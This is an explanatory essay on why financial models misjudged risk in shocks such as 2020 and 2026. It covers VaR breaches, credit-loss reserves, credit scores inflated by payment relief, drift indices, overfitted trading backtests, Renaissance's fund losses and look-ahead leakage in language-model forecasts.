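The Iran war began in late February 2026 and caused large moves in bond markets. IFR's *Banks' rates trading desks stumble in March volatility* (2026) reported losses at some banks' interest-rate desks. *Wall Street giants rack up VAR breaches* (Walker, 2026) reported that Goldman had three exceptions in the first quarter, the most of any major US bank. Three alone would not have raised the bank's multiplier, but it also had two in the second quarter of 2025 and one in the fourth.

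Walker notes that Goldman's multiplier rose above three for the first time in more than a decade. But Goldman's six exceptions in the first quarter of 2020 would have raised it to 3.5 without the relief, so anyone who judges the bank's model by its multiplier would miss its worst quarter of that period.

*Bank of America, Goldman hit with higher VAR capital multipliers* (Buttle, 2026) reported in November that exceptions at US banks more than doubled in the third quarter of 2026. Regulators did not repeat the general relief of 2020, and Bank of America and Goldman both faced higher capital multipliers.

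## Credit models in 2020 and the years after

VaR models underestimated trading losses in March 2020, but models of loan losses predicted a wave of defaults that never came, because the US government gave borrowers money and let many of them postpone payments. This relief also raised credit scores. In 2021 and 2022, lenders issued cards to people whose scores understated their risk, as credit models had done before 2008.

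### Losses predicted from unemployment

Banks usually lose more on their loans when unemployment rises. Feldman and Schmidt (2021), in *Government fiscal support protected banks from huge losses during the COVID-19 crisis*, fitted this relationship to quarterly data on US commercial banks from 1985 to early 2020:

*L*ₜ = 0.07 + 0.93*L*ₜ₋₁ + 0.29Δ*U*ₜ.

Here *L* is the annual rate of loan losses in percent, and Δ*U* is the change in the unemployment rate since the previous quarter, in percentage points. In the second quarter of 2020 unemployment rose from 3.8% to 13.1%. The loss rate had been 0.53%, so the model gives a loss rate of 0.07 + 0.93 × 0.53 + 0.29 × 9.3, or about 3.3%.

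| Quarter of 2020 | Unemployment | Predicted loss rate | Actual loss rate | Predicted losses | Actual losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 13.1% | 3.27% | 0.56% | $88.0 billion | $15.1 billion |
| Third | 8.8% | 1.87% | 0.47% | $49.3 billion | $12.4 billion |
| Fourth | 6.8% | 1.21% | 0.40% | $31.6 billion | $10.4 billion |

Over the three quarters, the model predicted 4.4 times the actual losses. By contrast, defaults on 2006 loans were 4.3 times what the frozen subprime model had predicted.

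Feldman and Schmidt used the actual unemployment rate, so a wrong economic forecast can't explain the gap. They treat the gap, about $130 billion, as a rough estimate of how much government aid helped banks. Some of it more likely comes from a fault in the model. Banks generally write off consumer loans only after four to six months of missed payments, so people who lost their jobs in April could hardly have caused such losses by June. The model also had to extrapolate, because unemployment rose more in the second quarter than during the whole previous crisis. But even without that quarter, predicted losses are 3.5 times actual losses.

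### Reserves built and released

A bank's loss reserve is its estimate of how much it will fail to recover on its loans, and adding to it reduces profit. On 1 January 2020 most large and mid-sized US banks adopted a new accounting rule called CECL, for current expected credit losses. The old rule let banks set money aside only for losses that were already probable. CECL requires them to use economic forecasts to estimate a loan's lifetime losses as soon as they make the loan.

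Loudis, Pechenik and colleagues (2021), in *New Accounting Framework Faces Its First Test*, compared banks under the two rules. In the table, each group's reserves at the end of 2019 equal 100.

| Date | Banks using CECL | Banks using the old rule |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2019 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 January 2020, after the change of rule | 137 | 100 |
| June 2020 | 213 | 132 |
| June 2021 | 164 | 132 |

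The CECL banks thus released about two thirds of their pandemic increase within a year. Only their reserves for commercial property loans kept rising. The FDIC's *Quarterly Banking Profile Fourth Quarter 2021* reports that the amount set aside by the whole industry fell by $163.3 billion, or 123.4%, from 2020 to 2021. That implies banks added about $132 billion in 2020 and took back about $31 billion in 2021. Payment relief could have just delayed the losses, but they had still not occurred by the end of 2021.

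A bank can reserve too much without having made a mistake. If it sees an even chance of losing $40 million or $160 million, it should reserve $100 million, even though the actual loss will be $60 million lower or higher. The regression is stronger evidence because it directly tests the link between unemployment and losses.

In 2020, reserves would have been far too large even with a perfect forecast of unemployment. Forecasting was also a real problem that year, and critics of the new rule blamed it. The ABA Banking Journal (2022), published by the American Bankers Association, argued that professional forecasters have a poor record of predicting changes in the economy, which makes reserves volatile.

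Banks can also override a model by judgement. A bank whose card model predicts losses of 8% might reserve for 5%, because it expects relief payments to keep borrowers solvent. A year later, with few missed payments in its data, the same model might predict 2%, and the bank might hold 4% in case borrowers fall behind when the aid ends. Such adjustments are hard to check. According to GARP's *With CECL in Force, Banks Remain Cautious on Loss Reserves*, the economic forecast was likely to affect reserves more than any other input, yet it was among the hardest to support with numbers. Retail Banker International reported that banks resisted investor pressure to cut reserves quickly in 2021, because they feared losing credibility if they had to rebuild them.

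In a February 2021 speech that Feldman and Schmidt quote, Randal Quarles, a vice chair of the Federal Reserve, warned that "borrower stress may be obscured by temporary stimulus". The US guidance on model risk then in force treated frequent overrides as a sign that a model needed revision. Banks could not easily revise their models in 2020 because they had no earlier data on how borrowers behave with so much aid, and a model refitted to the pandemic would have been wrong again once the aid stopped.

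### How payment relief changed credit records

In March 2020 Congress let homeowners with federally backed mortgages postpone payments for up to a year, an arrangement called forbearance. It also suspended payments on student loans held by the government. *Developments in the Credit Score Distribution over 2020* (Goodman, Li and colleagues, 2021) explains that the law required lenders to report loans with such relief as current. *Credit score transitions during the COVID-19 pandemic*, a post by the US consumer finance regulator, the CFPB, reports that for most paused student loans the credit file did not mention forbearance. Another lender reading the file could not tell whether the borrower had paid every month or not at all.

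This affected both the payment history that a credit model uses as a main input and the missed payments that it predicts. A lender that fitted a new model to records from 2020 would have counted some people who had stopped paying as good borrowers.

Average credit scores rose in 2020 even though unemployment reached a record 14.8% in April. Kowalik, Liu and Wang (2021) found in *Credit Scores Since the COVID-19 Outbreak* that the average household score went from about 712 in March to 719 in September. The score at the 5th percentile rose by 16 points, while the score at the 95th barely changed. After Lehman Brothers went bankrupt in 2008, a similar improvement took three years.

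Researchers disagree about why scores rose. Goodman and colleagues attribute the rise largely to forbearance, because low scores rose most and delinquencies fell most on mortgages and student loans, the debts that the law covered. Kowalik and colleagues attribute it mainly to lower credit card use. Households received government payments and had fewer places to spend them, so they used less of their card limits, which raises scores. A 10-percentage-point fall in the share of the limit used was associated with a score about nine points higher. They estimate that lower card use explains 30% to 45% of the second-quarter rise. They found too few households in forbearance to move the average score much.

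Their comparison of loan types left out student loans, for which forbearance was automatic. The median score of student borrowers who had been delinquent but not in default in 2019 rose from 501 to 575 in a year, according to the New York Fed's *Credit Score Impacts from Past Due Student Loan Payments* (2025).

The two teams may also disagree less than they seem to, because forbearance can explain little of the rise in mortgage borrowers' scores and still be a main reason the scores did not fall. eMarketer's *Fed issues warning on credit scoring system post-pandemic* gives an average rise of 14 points for homeowners who used forbearance and 7 for borrowers who did not. About 13% of mortgage borrowers used it, according to Insurance Journal's *Fed Warns Credit Scores 'May Lose Some Power' After Covid* (2021), so their extra gain lifted the average by only about one point. But without forbearance,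 many of them would have lost points for missed payments. If 5% of borrowers had each lost 100 points, the average would have dropped by five points.

Lower card balances were real but mostly temporary, and forbearance hid missed payments. Either could make a credit score overstate how well a borrower would pay once the relief ended, and that mattered more to lenders than the cause.

### Whether scores still ranked borrowers

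Credit cards issued after 2020 became seriously delinquent much faster than older ones. The CFPB's *Credit card delinquencies are higher than in 2019 because lenders took on more risk* found that it took about four years for 8% of the cards issued in 2016 to be at least 90 days late. Cards issued in 2021 reached that share in just over two years, and cards issued in 2022 in less than two.

The CFPB then looked at each consumer's score rank, the percentage of consumers with a lower score. The average new cardholder ranked around 50 from 2014 to 2019, but had dropped to 42 by 2021. When the CFPB reweighted the later vintages to match the mix of ranks in the 2016 to 2019 vintages, almost all of the difference disappeared.

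The scores therefore still ranked borrowers by risk but were no longer well calibrated. If everyone's score rises by 10 points while nobody's risk changes, a lender that keeps its cut-off at 660 will accept people who used to score between 650 and 659. Lenders also lowered their standards somewhat in 2021 and early 2022, and the CFPB could not determine how much of the extra risk they had taken on deliberately. The Boston Fed's *Are Recently Issued Credit Card Accounts More Risky?* found that by the end of 2024 the average score of new cardholders was above its pre-pandemic level.

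A stable average can hide errors about particular people. Sánchez and Mori (2023), in *The Role of Credit Scores in the Recent Rise in Credit Card Delinquency*, studied people whose scores had recently climbed from below 600 to above it. People in this group had always been delinquent more often than cardholders in general, but the gap was much wider for those whose scores rose during the pandemic. This suggests that their new scores were too high, though a comparison with people who had similar scores but no recent improvement would be stronger evidence.

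The rise in scores also distorted reports on subprime borrowers. During the pandemic, the share of consumers with scores below 620 fell from about 23% to 18%, leaving the weakest borrowers in the subprime group. By the third quarter of 2023, 15.2% of subprime car-loan balances were delinquent, the highest rate since 2000. *The Effects of Credit Score Migration on Subprime Auto Loan and Credit Card Delinquencies* (Driscoll, Flagg and colleagues, 2024) grouped borrowers by their scores at the end of 2019 instead and found a delinquency rate of 10.4%.

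Some of that difference probably comes from using scores almost four years old, because old scores separate good borrowers from bad ones less well. In a rough comparison, the recent scores still ranked borrowers better than the pre-pandemic scores from 2019, because they put slightly more of the delinquent debt into a smaller subprime group. Borrowers who were subprime by their recent scores held 17% of car-loan balances and about 74% of delinquent balances. Those who were subprime by their 2019 scores held 24% of balances and about 72% of delinquent balances.

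Car loan borrowers also had more to pay each month than earlier borrowers with the same score and income, which a score alone can't capture. As vehicle prices and interest rates rose, monthly payments went up by nearly 30% between 2020 and 2023, according to *A Note on Recent Dynamics of Consumer Delinquency Rates* (Adams, Barnes and colleagues, 2025). Federal Reserve research cited in *Do Recent Auto Loan Delinquency Rates Overstate Borrower Distress?* (Cheney, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) found that higher payments account for about 40% of the increase in two-year delinquency rates between the end of 2019 and the end of 2022.

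Lenders' treatment of overdue loans also changed. In the third quarter of 2025, 1.68% of car loans were at least 60 days late, the highest share since 2008. But Cheney and colleagues found that the rate at which subprime borrowers first fell behind had been fairly stable since late 2022. The overdue share grew mainly because loans stayed overdue longer before the borrower caught up or the lender wrote them off. They suggest that lenders were granting more extensions. Anyone who judged a default model by the overdue share would have partly blamed the model for loans staying overdue longer.

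### The return of missed student-loan payments

The pause on federal student loans lasted until September 2023, and for another year the government did not report missed payments to credit bureaus. By September 2024 borrowers were more than 30 days late on an estimated 15.6% of student debt, slightly more than before the pandemic, but credit files showed a delinquency rate below 1%.

The missed payments began to appear in early 2025, and the recorded delinquency rate jumped to nearly 8%. The New York Fed had already used data from 2016 to 2019 to estimate how far a new delinquency would lower a credit score. The table compares those estimates with the actual drops it reported in *Student Loan Delinquencies Are Back, and Credit Scores Take a Tumble* (2025).

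| Score before the delinquency appeared | Borrowers | Estimated average drop | Actual average drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 620 | 3.2 million | 87 points | 74 points |
| 620 to 719 | 2.0 million | 143 to 165 points | 140 points |
| Above 720 | 0.4 million | 165 to 171 points | 177 points |

The scoring formula reacted to a missed payment much as it had before the pandemic, but its scores had been misleading because the payment records were incomplete. In late 2024, a lender might have approved a borrower whose score was 680 but would drop to about 540 a few months later.

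Older records would not have identified most of these borrowers either. The New York Fed's *Federal Student Loan Defaults Return After Pandemic Pause* (2026) counted about 3.6 million new defaults in the two quarters to March 2026. More than three quarters of these borrowers had not been behind on student loans in 2019, many because they had no loan or no payment due. Of the defaulted borrowers with credit cards, 56% were behind on at least one. The wider effect was small, because delinquent and newly defaulted student borrowers owed 2% of credit card debt.

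### Machine-learning models in two shocks

In August 2020 the Bank of England surveyed 26 banks, which held about 88% of UK bank assets. Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew (2020) report in *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science in UK banking* that about 35% of the banks (roughly nine) said the pandemic had made their machine-learning models perform worse. They think this was probably because unemployment and mortgage forbearance had changed so much that banks had to recalibrate their models, including traditional ones.

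The survey did not measure how much worse the models had become. It was also conducted in August 2020, when relief was still preventing or hiding defaults, which limits what it can show about credit models. Errors can appear sooner in the systems for detecting fraud and money laundering that the survey also covered.

Gambacorta, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *How do machine learning and non-traditional data affect credit scoring?*, compared traditional credit models with one that used machine learning and non-traditional data, across an earlier shock. They used loan records from a leading Chinese financial technology company for May to September 2017. A change in the regulation of shadow banking, which is lending outside ordinary banks, then reduced the supply of credit and made it harder for borrowers to repay. They found that the machine learning model predicted losses and defaults better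 than the traditional models after the shock.

The result is encouraging for machine learning, but part of the advantage may come from the additional data. The test also covered only one lender and one kind of shock. A model that can identify borrowers who depend on new credit may do well when credit becomes scarce, but it would have had no past example of a government paying people's bills.

### What a drift alarm can detect

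Bholat and colleagues describe monitoring for drift, meaning changes in the data or in the relationships within them, as a key challenge for banks. Lenders often use the population stability index (PSI), which compares the mix of current applicants with the mix in the data used to build the model:

PSI = Σ (*a*ᵢ − *e*ᵢ) × ln(*a*ᵢ / *e*ᵢ),

where *e*ᵢ is the original share of applicants in score band *i* and *a*ᵢ is the share now. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means little change and a value above 0.25 calls for action.

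In the earlier example of a lender whose three score bands default at 1%, 3% and 9% a year, the shares of the bands moved from 60%, 30% and 10% to 30%, 40% and 30%. The index for that change is

(−0.3 × ln 0.5) + (0.1 × ln 1.33) + (0.2 × ln 3) = 0.46.

The table adds a year in which default rates triple, and a case in which relief moves some borrowers into better bands without making them less likely to default.

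| Case | Shares of the three bands | PSI | Predicted default rate | Actual default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riskier mix of applicants | 30%, 40%, 30% | 0.46 | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Same mix, default rates triple | 60%, 30%, 10% | 0 | 2.4% | 7.2% |
| Same people, higher scores | 68%, 26%, 6% | 0.04 | 2.0% | 2.4% |

The alarm is triggered only in the first case, where the model's prediction is exactly right. It isn't triggered when default rates triple, because the formula doesn't use data on defaults.

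The actual rise in scores would have been just as easy to miss. If the subprime share falls from 23% to 18% and all other borrowers are counted as one group, the index is only 0.015. Using more bands would give a higher value, but the index would still not show whether borrowers had become safer or only looked safer.

Lenders could have learned more by applying the index to score ranks. In the CFPB's data, people ranked between 10 and 14 received 2.6% of new cards from 2016 to 2019 and 5.8% from 2020 to 2023. That band, one of twenty, adds 0.026 to the index.

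A lender has to compare predictions with payments to detect a change in default rates. It can start with payments missed in a loan's first few months instead of waiting two years for defaults. In 2020 many missed payments did not show up in credit files, but a lender still knew which of its own customers had stopped paying, even if it had to report them as current.

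## Overfitted trading backtests and the losses of 2020

When a trading strategy starts to lose money, the investor can't be sure that it ever worked. The market may have changed, or the researcher may have inflated the backtest by trying many versions of the strategy and keeping the one that best fitted past prices. A lender whose scorecard fails in a recession usually knows that it worked in earlier years, because real borrowers repaid their loans.

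How an investor should respond to the losses depends on whether the market changed or the strategy was overfitted. If the market changed, it can make sense to refit the strategy to newer data or wait for old conditions to return. If the strategy was overfitted, waiting won't help, and refitting it means searching through noise again.

### The best of many worthless strategies

In *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (2014), Bailey, Borwein and colleagues calculated how good a worthless strategy can look when a researcher picks it from a large set. They measured performance by the annual Sharpe ratio, which compares a strategy's average return with its volatility.

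A strategy with no skill has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, but its measured ratio varies by chance. If each return has a standard deviation of σ, the average of *q* returns a year over *y* years has a standard error of σ/√(*qy*). Dividing the average by σ and multiplying by √*q* gives the annualized Sharpe ratio, which has a standard error of 1/√*y* whatever the value of *q*. With one year of data, the measured ratio therefore roughly follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

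Suppose a researcher tests ten such strategies on one year of prices. If Φ(*x*) is the probability that one draw falls below *x*, the probability that all ten do is Φ(*x*)¹⁰. This equals one half when *x* is 1.5, so there is an even chance that the best of the ten has a Sharpe ratio above 1.5. For the average of the best among *N* independent strategies, Bailey and colleagues use the approximation

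E[best] ≈ (1/√*y*) × {(1 − γ)Φ⁻¹[1 − 1/*N*] + γΦ⁻¹[1 − 1/(*Ne*)]},

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, *e* is about 2.718 and γ is a constant of about 0.577. They also solve the equation for *y*, which gives the minimum backtest length, the number of years at which the best worthless strategy has an expected ratio of only 1.

| Strategies tried | Expected best Sharpe ratio, 1 year of data | 5 years | 10 years | Minimum backtest length |
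|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.39 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 1.9 years |
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 2.5 years |
| 45 | 2.24 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 5.0 years |
| 100 | 2.53 | 1.13 | 0.80 | 6.4 years |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.46 | 1.03 | 10.6 years |

A rule with only seven on-off settings has 128 versions, and the best of them has an expected ratio above 2.6 on a year of data.

A backtest that meets the "minimum backtest length" can still mislead, and Bailey and colleagues call the minimum necessary but not sufficient. With 45 worthless strategies and five years of data, the best one still beats a Sharpe ratio of 1 about 44% of the time. To cut that risk to 5%, an investor would have to require a ratio of about 1.36.

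They also show the problem using about four years of daily prices generated as a random walk, in which past price changes contain no information about future ones. They tested 8,800 monthly trading rules on these prices. The best rule bought on the 11th business day of each month, held for four days and had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. A standard test that did not account for the other 8,799 rules gave a less than 1% chance that this rule's true Sharpe ratio was below zero.

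The formula would predict a best ratio of about 1.9 for 8,800 independent rules. The actual best was 1.27, about what 100 independent rules would produce, probably because most of the rules were near copies of one another, such as holding for four days or for five. The comparison is rough because it uses a single simulated price series, but it shows that a researcher who counts every version will overstate the size of the search.

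Bailey and colleagues write that with such a rule "the effect was never there". A fund manager who lost money trading it might still tell clients that competitors had discovered the pattern and traded on it until it disappeared.

They also argue that overfitted strategies tend to lose money, because good backtest performance is followed by a reversal. The reversal in their first simulation is partly arithmetic, because they adjusted each strategy so that its average return over the whole period was zero, which forces a bad second half to follow a good first half. Real strategies have no such constraint. In a second simulation, profits drifted back towards a long-run level, which is more realistic for prices that traders have pushed too far. Without an effect of this kind, an overfitted strategy should earn about nothing before trading costs.

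### Correcting for the search

Hold-out data give less protection for trading strategies than for credit models. If a worthless strategy has a 5% chance of passing a test on data the researcher set aside, and the researcher tests 20 such strategies, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Market history is also public, so a researcher who designs a strategy in 2021 and "holds out" 2020 already knows what happened that year.

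Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, proposed a correction for the number of trials and for returns that don't follow a normal distribution. The deflated Sharpe ratio is a probability:

DSR = Φ[(*S* − *S*₀)√(*T* − 1) / √(1 − *g*₃*S* + (*g*₄ − 1)*S*²/4)].

*S* is the measured Sharpe ratio per period, before annualizing, and *T* is the number of returns. *S*₀ is the highest Sharpe ratio to expect among the strategies tried if all were worthless. The skewness *g*₃ is negative when large losses are more common than large gains, and the kurtosis *g*₄ is above 3 when extreme returns are more common than in a normal distribution.

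A strategy might have an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over five years of daily returns. If it was the only one tried, *S*₀ is zero and the formula gives 99.96%. If it was the best of 45, *S*₀ is equivalent to an annual ratio of 1.0 and the formula gives 87%, too low for a researcher who requires 95%. Rather extreme returns, with skewness −3 and kurtosis 30, lower the 87% only to 83%, so in this example the number of strategies tried matters much more than the shape of the returns.

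The deflated ratio is a cautious measure. The best of 45 independent worthless strategies would reach 1.5 over five years only about 1.8% of the time, which is stronger evidence of skill than a deflated ratio of 87% suggests. The formula is stricter because it compares the strategy with one whose true ratio is 1.0. Some extra caution is reasonable, since researchers seldom record every version they tried. But the correction for large losses works only if the backtest contains some. A strategy that makes steady small gains and collapses once in 20 years may show no skewness in a five-year record.

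Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2015), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, take another approach, which uses the results of all the versions tried:

1. Divide the backtest period into an even number of blocks, such as 16.
2. Choose eight blocks and find the version that performed best on them.
3. Rank that version against all the others on the remaining eight blocks.
4. Repeat this for each of the 12,870 ways to choose eight blocks from 16.

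The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of these splits in which the chosen version ranks below the median on the test blocks, which were not used to choose it. If all the versions are worthless, the share should be about half. In one of the paper's examples, it was 74%, and the chosen version lost money on the test blocks in about 78% of the splits. For a real investment strategy, the two figures were about 4% and 3%.

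The second figure helps to separate overfitting from other problems. If the chosen version keeps beating the median but still loses money, the selection worked and the whole family of strategies did badly for some other reason. However, a researcher can lower the estimated probability of overfitting just by adding versions that are sure to do badly, since any tolerable strategy will then rank above the median. And because every block comes from the same history, a strategy with a probability near zero can still fail immediately after the data end.

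### Returns after the backtest ended

Researchers can measure the two causes by following strategies after their backtests end. McLean and Pontiff (2013), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, did this for 97 characteristics that academic studies had found to predict stock returns. They compared each characteristic's return over three periods: the original study's sample, the time between the end of that sample and publication, and the time after publication.

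Returns were 26% lower in the later data and 58% lower after publication. A strategy that earned 1% a month in the original study would have earned an average of 0.74% and then 0.42%. The first drop came before publication, so McLean and Pontiff treat 26% as an upper limit on the effect of searching through data. They attribute the other 32 percentage points to investors who read the research and traded on it.

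Two further results support the trading explanation. Returns stayed higher for portfolios concentrated in stocks that are risky or expensive to trade, where competitors would find it hardest to remove the profit. After publication, the portfolios' returns also became more correlated with those of other published strategies, as expected if the same investors had started to trade them all. The quantitative funds suffered from this kind of overlap in August 2007. The decline was also larger for strategies with higher original returns, but this could reflect either trading or luck, because a high return attracts more traders and is also more likely to include luck.

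Strategies designed for sale did worse. Alpha Architect (2018) summarizes a study of about 215 strategies that 17 investment banks offered to clients, with backtests averaging 10.7 years and live records averaging 4.6 years. Sharpe ratios fell by at least half in every asset class, and only 18 strategies matched or beat their backtest. The ratios fell mainly because returns fell, not because volatility rose. Competition may account for some of the drop, but banks also have a commercial reason to launch the strategies with the best-looking backtests.

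Wiecki and colleagues (2016) studied 888 strategies that users had written on Quantopian, an online backtesting platform, and compared each backtest with at least six months of later performance. The backtest Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later results. Volatility and the worst loss in the backtest predicted later results better. Strategies that their writers had backtested more often showed a wider gap between backtest and later performance.

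The first of these findings is weaker evidence of overfitting than it seems. Over six months, a measured Sharpe ratio has a standard error of 1.4. If the strategies' true ratios had a standard deviation of 0.5, five-year backtests without any overfitting would explain only about 6% of the variation in six-month results. The link with the number of backtests is more convincing, because short records alone wouldn't produce it.

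### Renaissance's funds in 2020

Renaissance Technologies was the world's largest quantitative hedge fund firm in 2020. Its three funds for outside clients all lost heavily that year, according to investor letters described in Bloomberg's *Renaissance Clients Pull Out After Firm’s Rotten Run of Results*. Its Medallion fund, which has been open only to insiders since 2005, gained 76%, according to one of the fund's investors quoted in Institutional Investor's *Renaissance’s Medallion Fund Surged 76% in 2020*, which also gives the returns for 2008.

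| Fund | Return in 2008 | Return in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Medallion (insiders) | +82.4% | +76% |
| Institutional Equities | −16% | −19% |
| Institutional Diversified Alpha | not yet launched | −32% |
| Institutional Diversified Global Equities | – | −31% |

The largest of the outside funds, Institutional Equities, fell behind the market in the recovery. It lost 14% in the first quarter, while the S&P 500 lost almost 20%. From April to December the index gained 47%, but the fund's figures imply it lost another 6%.

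Renaissance attributed this to its hedging. The fund estimates how strongly the shares it holds move with the market and takes opposite positions to offset part of that movement. The firm told clients that it had hedged too little during the March crash and then too much from April to June because its models had "overcompensated" for the first mistake. Many banks' VaR models similarly underestimated risk when a crisis began and overestimated it after the crisis had passed.

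In a September letter quoted in Bloomberg's *Renaissance, Two Sigma Drop as Quants Navigate Chaos* (2020), the firm wrote that its funds depend on "models that are trained on historical data" and would naturally perform abnormally in an abnormal year. By December it was telling clients that its own model implied that such bad results were "not shocking" in a record that long. These explanations are hard to reconcile, because if 2020 was unlike anything in the data, a model built on those data can't be used to estimate how often such a year should occur.

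Medallion's success shows that a strategy based on past prices could still make money in 2020. Its investor attributed the difference between Medallion and the outside equity fund to Medallion's greater use of borrowed money and its much shorter holding periods, which let it adapt faster. The outside fund held positions for six months to a year. The same contrast appeared in 2008, which makes speed a plausible explanation, but the funds also differed in size and in what they traded.

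Other funds lost money at the same time. According to Bloomberg, an index of 480 quantitative hedge funds fell 8.4% from January to October, while hedge funds in general gained 1.2%. Market-neutral quantitative equity funds fell 16.3%. At the rival firm Two Sigma, one fund lost 23% and another gained 5%, while D.E. Shaw's main fund gained about 15%. Losses were therefore common among similar share-picking strategies but far from universal among funds that used models.

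### The momentum reversal of 9 November

A momentum strategy buys stocks that have recently done well and shorts those that have done badly. By autumn 2020, that meant owning technology companies and betting against airlines, hotels and shops. On 9 November, Pfizer announced that its Covid-19 vaccine appeared to be 90% effective, and the shorted stocks soared. *The value rally that never was*, an article in Risk, reports a correlation of −66% between S&P 500 stocks' returns that day and their returns from 20 February to 30 October.

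The US momentum strategy tracked by the index company MSCI lost nearly 5% in one day, most of what it had gained in nine months (*Are Momentum’s Wings Finally Starting to Melt?*, 2020). Brown (2020) found in *Pfizer Vaccine Announcement Puts Momentum in the ICU* that it was momentum's worst day since at least 1999 in most regions, and about twice as bad as the previous worst in the US. The loss was between seven and ten standard deviations, based on the previous Friday's volatility forecast.

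Jon Quigley, a fund manager quoted in Bloomberg's *Quant Shock That Never Could Happen Hits Wall Street Models*, put the odds against such a day, partly as a joke, at a 16-digit number followed by 63 zeros. Under a normal distribution, those odds imply a loss of about 19 standard deviations. The difference between this figure and Brown's again shows how much such numbers depend on the volatility estimate.

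Longer histories did contain momentum crashes. In Bloomberg's *Chaos in Factor Land Puts Quants on Hunt for Accidental Exposure*, market strategist John Kolovos said that momentum had almost always crashed as markets recovered from a major low. Momentum didn't crash when the recovery began in spring 2020, so a manager who relied on this pattern would have expected the crash about seven months too early.

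MSCI's measure of crowding had also been high for momentum since April. But bets against high-momentum stocks had been building since July, and anyone who joined them then had to wait four months for the crash. Two days after the crash, momentum had its best day since June. The loss was sudden and had an obvious outside cause, and such a quick rebound makes it unlikely that the strategy had stopped working for good.

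### Telling the two causes apart

The timing of losses is usually the best evidence of whether a strategy was overfitted or the market changed. An overfitted strategy performs worse than its backtest as soon as it meets new data, while a strategy that worked until the market changed should have a good live record up to that point.

| Evidence | If the backtest was overfitted | If the market changed |
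|---|---|---|
| Start of the shortfall | First months of live trading | A later date, often with a known event |
| Similar strategies at other firms | No particular connection | Losses at about the same time |
| Slightly different versions of the rule | Often weak in the backtest too | Good in the backtest, then poor |
| Data the researcher never used, such as older or foreign prices | Weak | Often good before the change |

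None of these signs is conclusive. A market can change in the month a fund opens. Firms that search the same price history can find the same false pattern, and they will lose money together if one of them has to sell. Competition after publication, by contrast, makes returns fade over years rather than drop on a clear date.

By these tests, a change in market conditions explains most of Renaissance's losses in 2020. The equity fund had traded real money since 2005, its trouble began with the crash, and similar funds lost money in the same months. Overfitting may still have played a smaller part. The fund originally aimed to beat the S&P 500 by four to six percentage points a year, according to Bloomberg's *Simons Makes Billions While Renaissance Investors Fume at Losses*. Its reported returns imply that it had beaten the index by only about two points a year through 2019. Inflated backtests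 could explain that gap, but so could an ambitious target or the difficulty of investing tens of billions of dollars.

Clients withdrew or asked to withdraw at least $5 billion in the months after 1 December 2020. The equity fund lost another 9.5% in January 2021 but finished the year up 20%, according to the data company YCharts, so a client who left at the end of January missed a gain of about a third. The fund gained more than 22% in 2024, then lost 14.4% in October 2025, as Institutional Investor reported. It was up 12.3% for 2026 by the end of October (Hedgeweek's *Renaissance Technologies gains 6% in October as hedge fund peers suffer losses*). Some of these gains came from the rising stock market, so they don't prove that the models had recovered.

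One year of returns is weak evidence of a strategy's quality, because the standard error of a one-year Sharpe ratio is about 1. Suppose an investor is 80% sure that a strategy has a true ratio of 1 and thinks that otherwise it is worthless, with a true ratio of 0. If the strategy then has a terrible year, with a ratio of −1, that result is about 4.5 times as likely if the strategy is worthless, so the investor's confidence should fall only to 47%.

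The investor also can't tell from the bad year why the strategy is worthless, if it is. An overfitted strategy and one that has stopped working both have a true ratio of zero from then on, so the same losses are equally likely with either. More data would help show whether the strategy is worthless, but slowly. A true ratio of 1 needs four years of returns to stand two standard errors above zero, and a true ratio of 0.5 needs 16 years, which is long enough for the market to change again.

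## Language models tested on years they have already read about

Researchers can inflate a backtest's results by trying many strategies on the same prices, but a language model's results can be inflated on the first attempt, because its training text may describe what happened next. Language models are programs that learn to predict the next word from enormous collections of text. Researchers use them to forecast the economy and to build trading agents, which read news and prices and choose whether to buy, sell or hold. The training text of a recent model includes many accounts of the crashes of 2008 and 2020, so the model can score well in a backtest covering those years by recalling the crashes instead of predicting them.

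### A forecast dated February 2020

Suppose a researcher gives a model this prompt: "Today is 15 February 2020. Use no knowledge of later events. The Federal Reserve's interest rate is 1.5%, the US economy grew by 2.3% over the past year, and inflation is 2.5%. Forecast the interest rate a year from now." Most economists in February 2020 would have forecast a rate not far below 1.5%. The Federal Reserve instead cut the rate to zero a month later and kept it there for two years.

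If the model answers 0%, it may have recalled the cut. An answer of 1.5% doesn't rule out recall, because the model may be imitating a typical forecast from that month. Its reasoning may not show whether it used recall either. The virus was already in the news, so a model could justify selling airline shares with facts available that day, even if it picked out those facts only because of later text in its training data.

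A forecast of this kind has the form

*ŷ* = *f*(*x*ₜ, θₛ),

where *x*ₜ is the information in the prompt, up to date *t*, and θₛ stands for the model's parameters, learned from data up to date *s*. An ordinary check for look-ahead leakage makes sure that *x* contains nothing from after *t*. With a language model, *s* must not be later than *t* either. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, prove that when *s* is later, the answers can't reveal how the same model would have forecast without the later text.

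Some leaks are easy to spot. Yan and Tang's conference poster *DatedGPT* describes an experiment in which a model read earnings calls from 2019 and listed the companies' risks for 2020. The term "COVID-19" appeared in 6.8% of its answers, although nobody used it until February 2020.

*ChatGPT and Deepseek* (2025) reports that GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model with training text up to September 2021, predicted stock returns especially well during the 2008 crisis, and presents this as a sign of skill. It compares GPT-3.5 with BERT, a Google model from 2018, and argues that if leakage explained GPT-3.5's advantage, the advantage would appear only after 2018. This is open to dispute because both models' training text extends past 2008, and GPT-3.5 is much larger, so it could have retained more about the crisis.

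### What models recall when told not to

Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose training data end in October 2023, for the US unemployment rate in each month. Its answers were off by an average of 0.03 percentage points for 1990 to September 2023, and by 0.26 points for the next 17 months.

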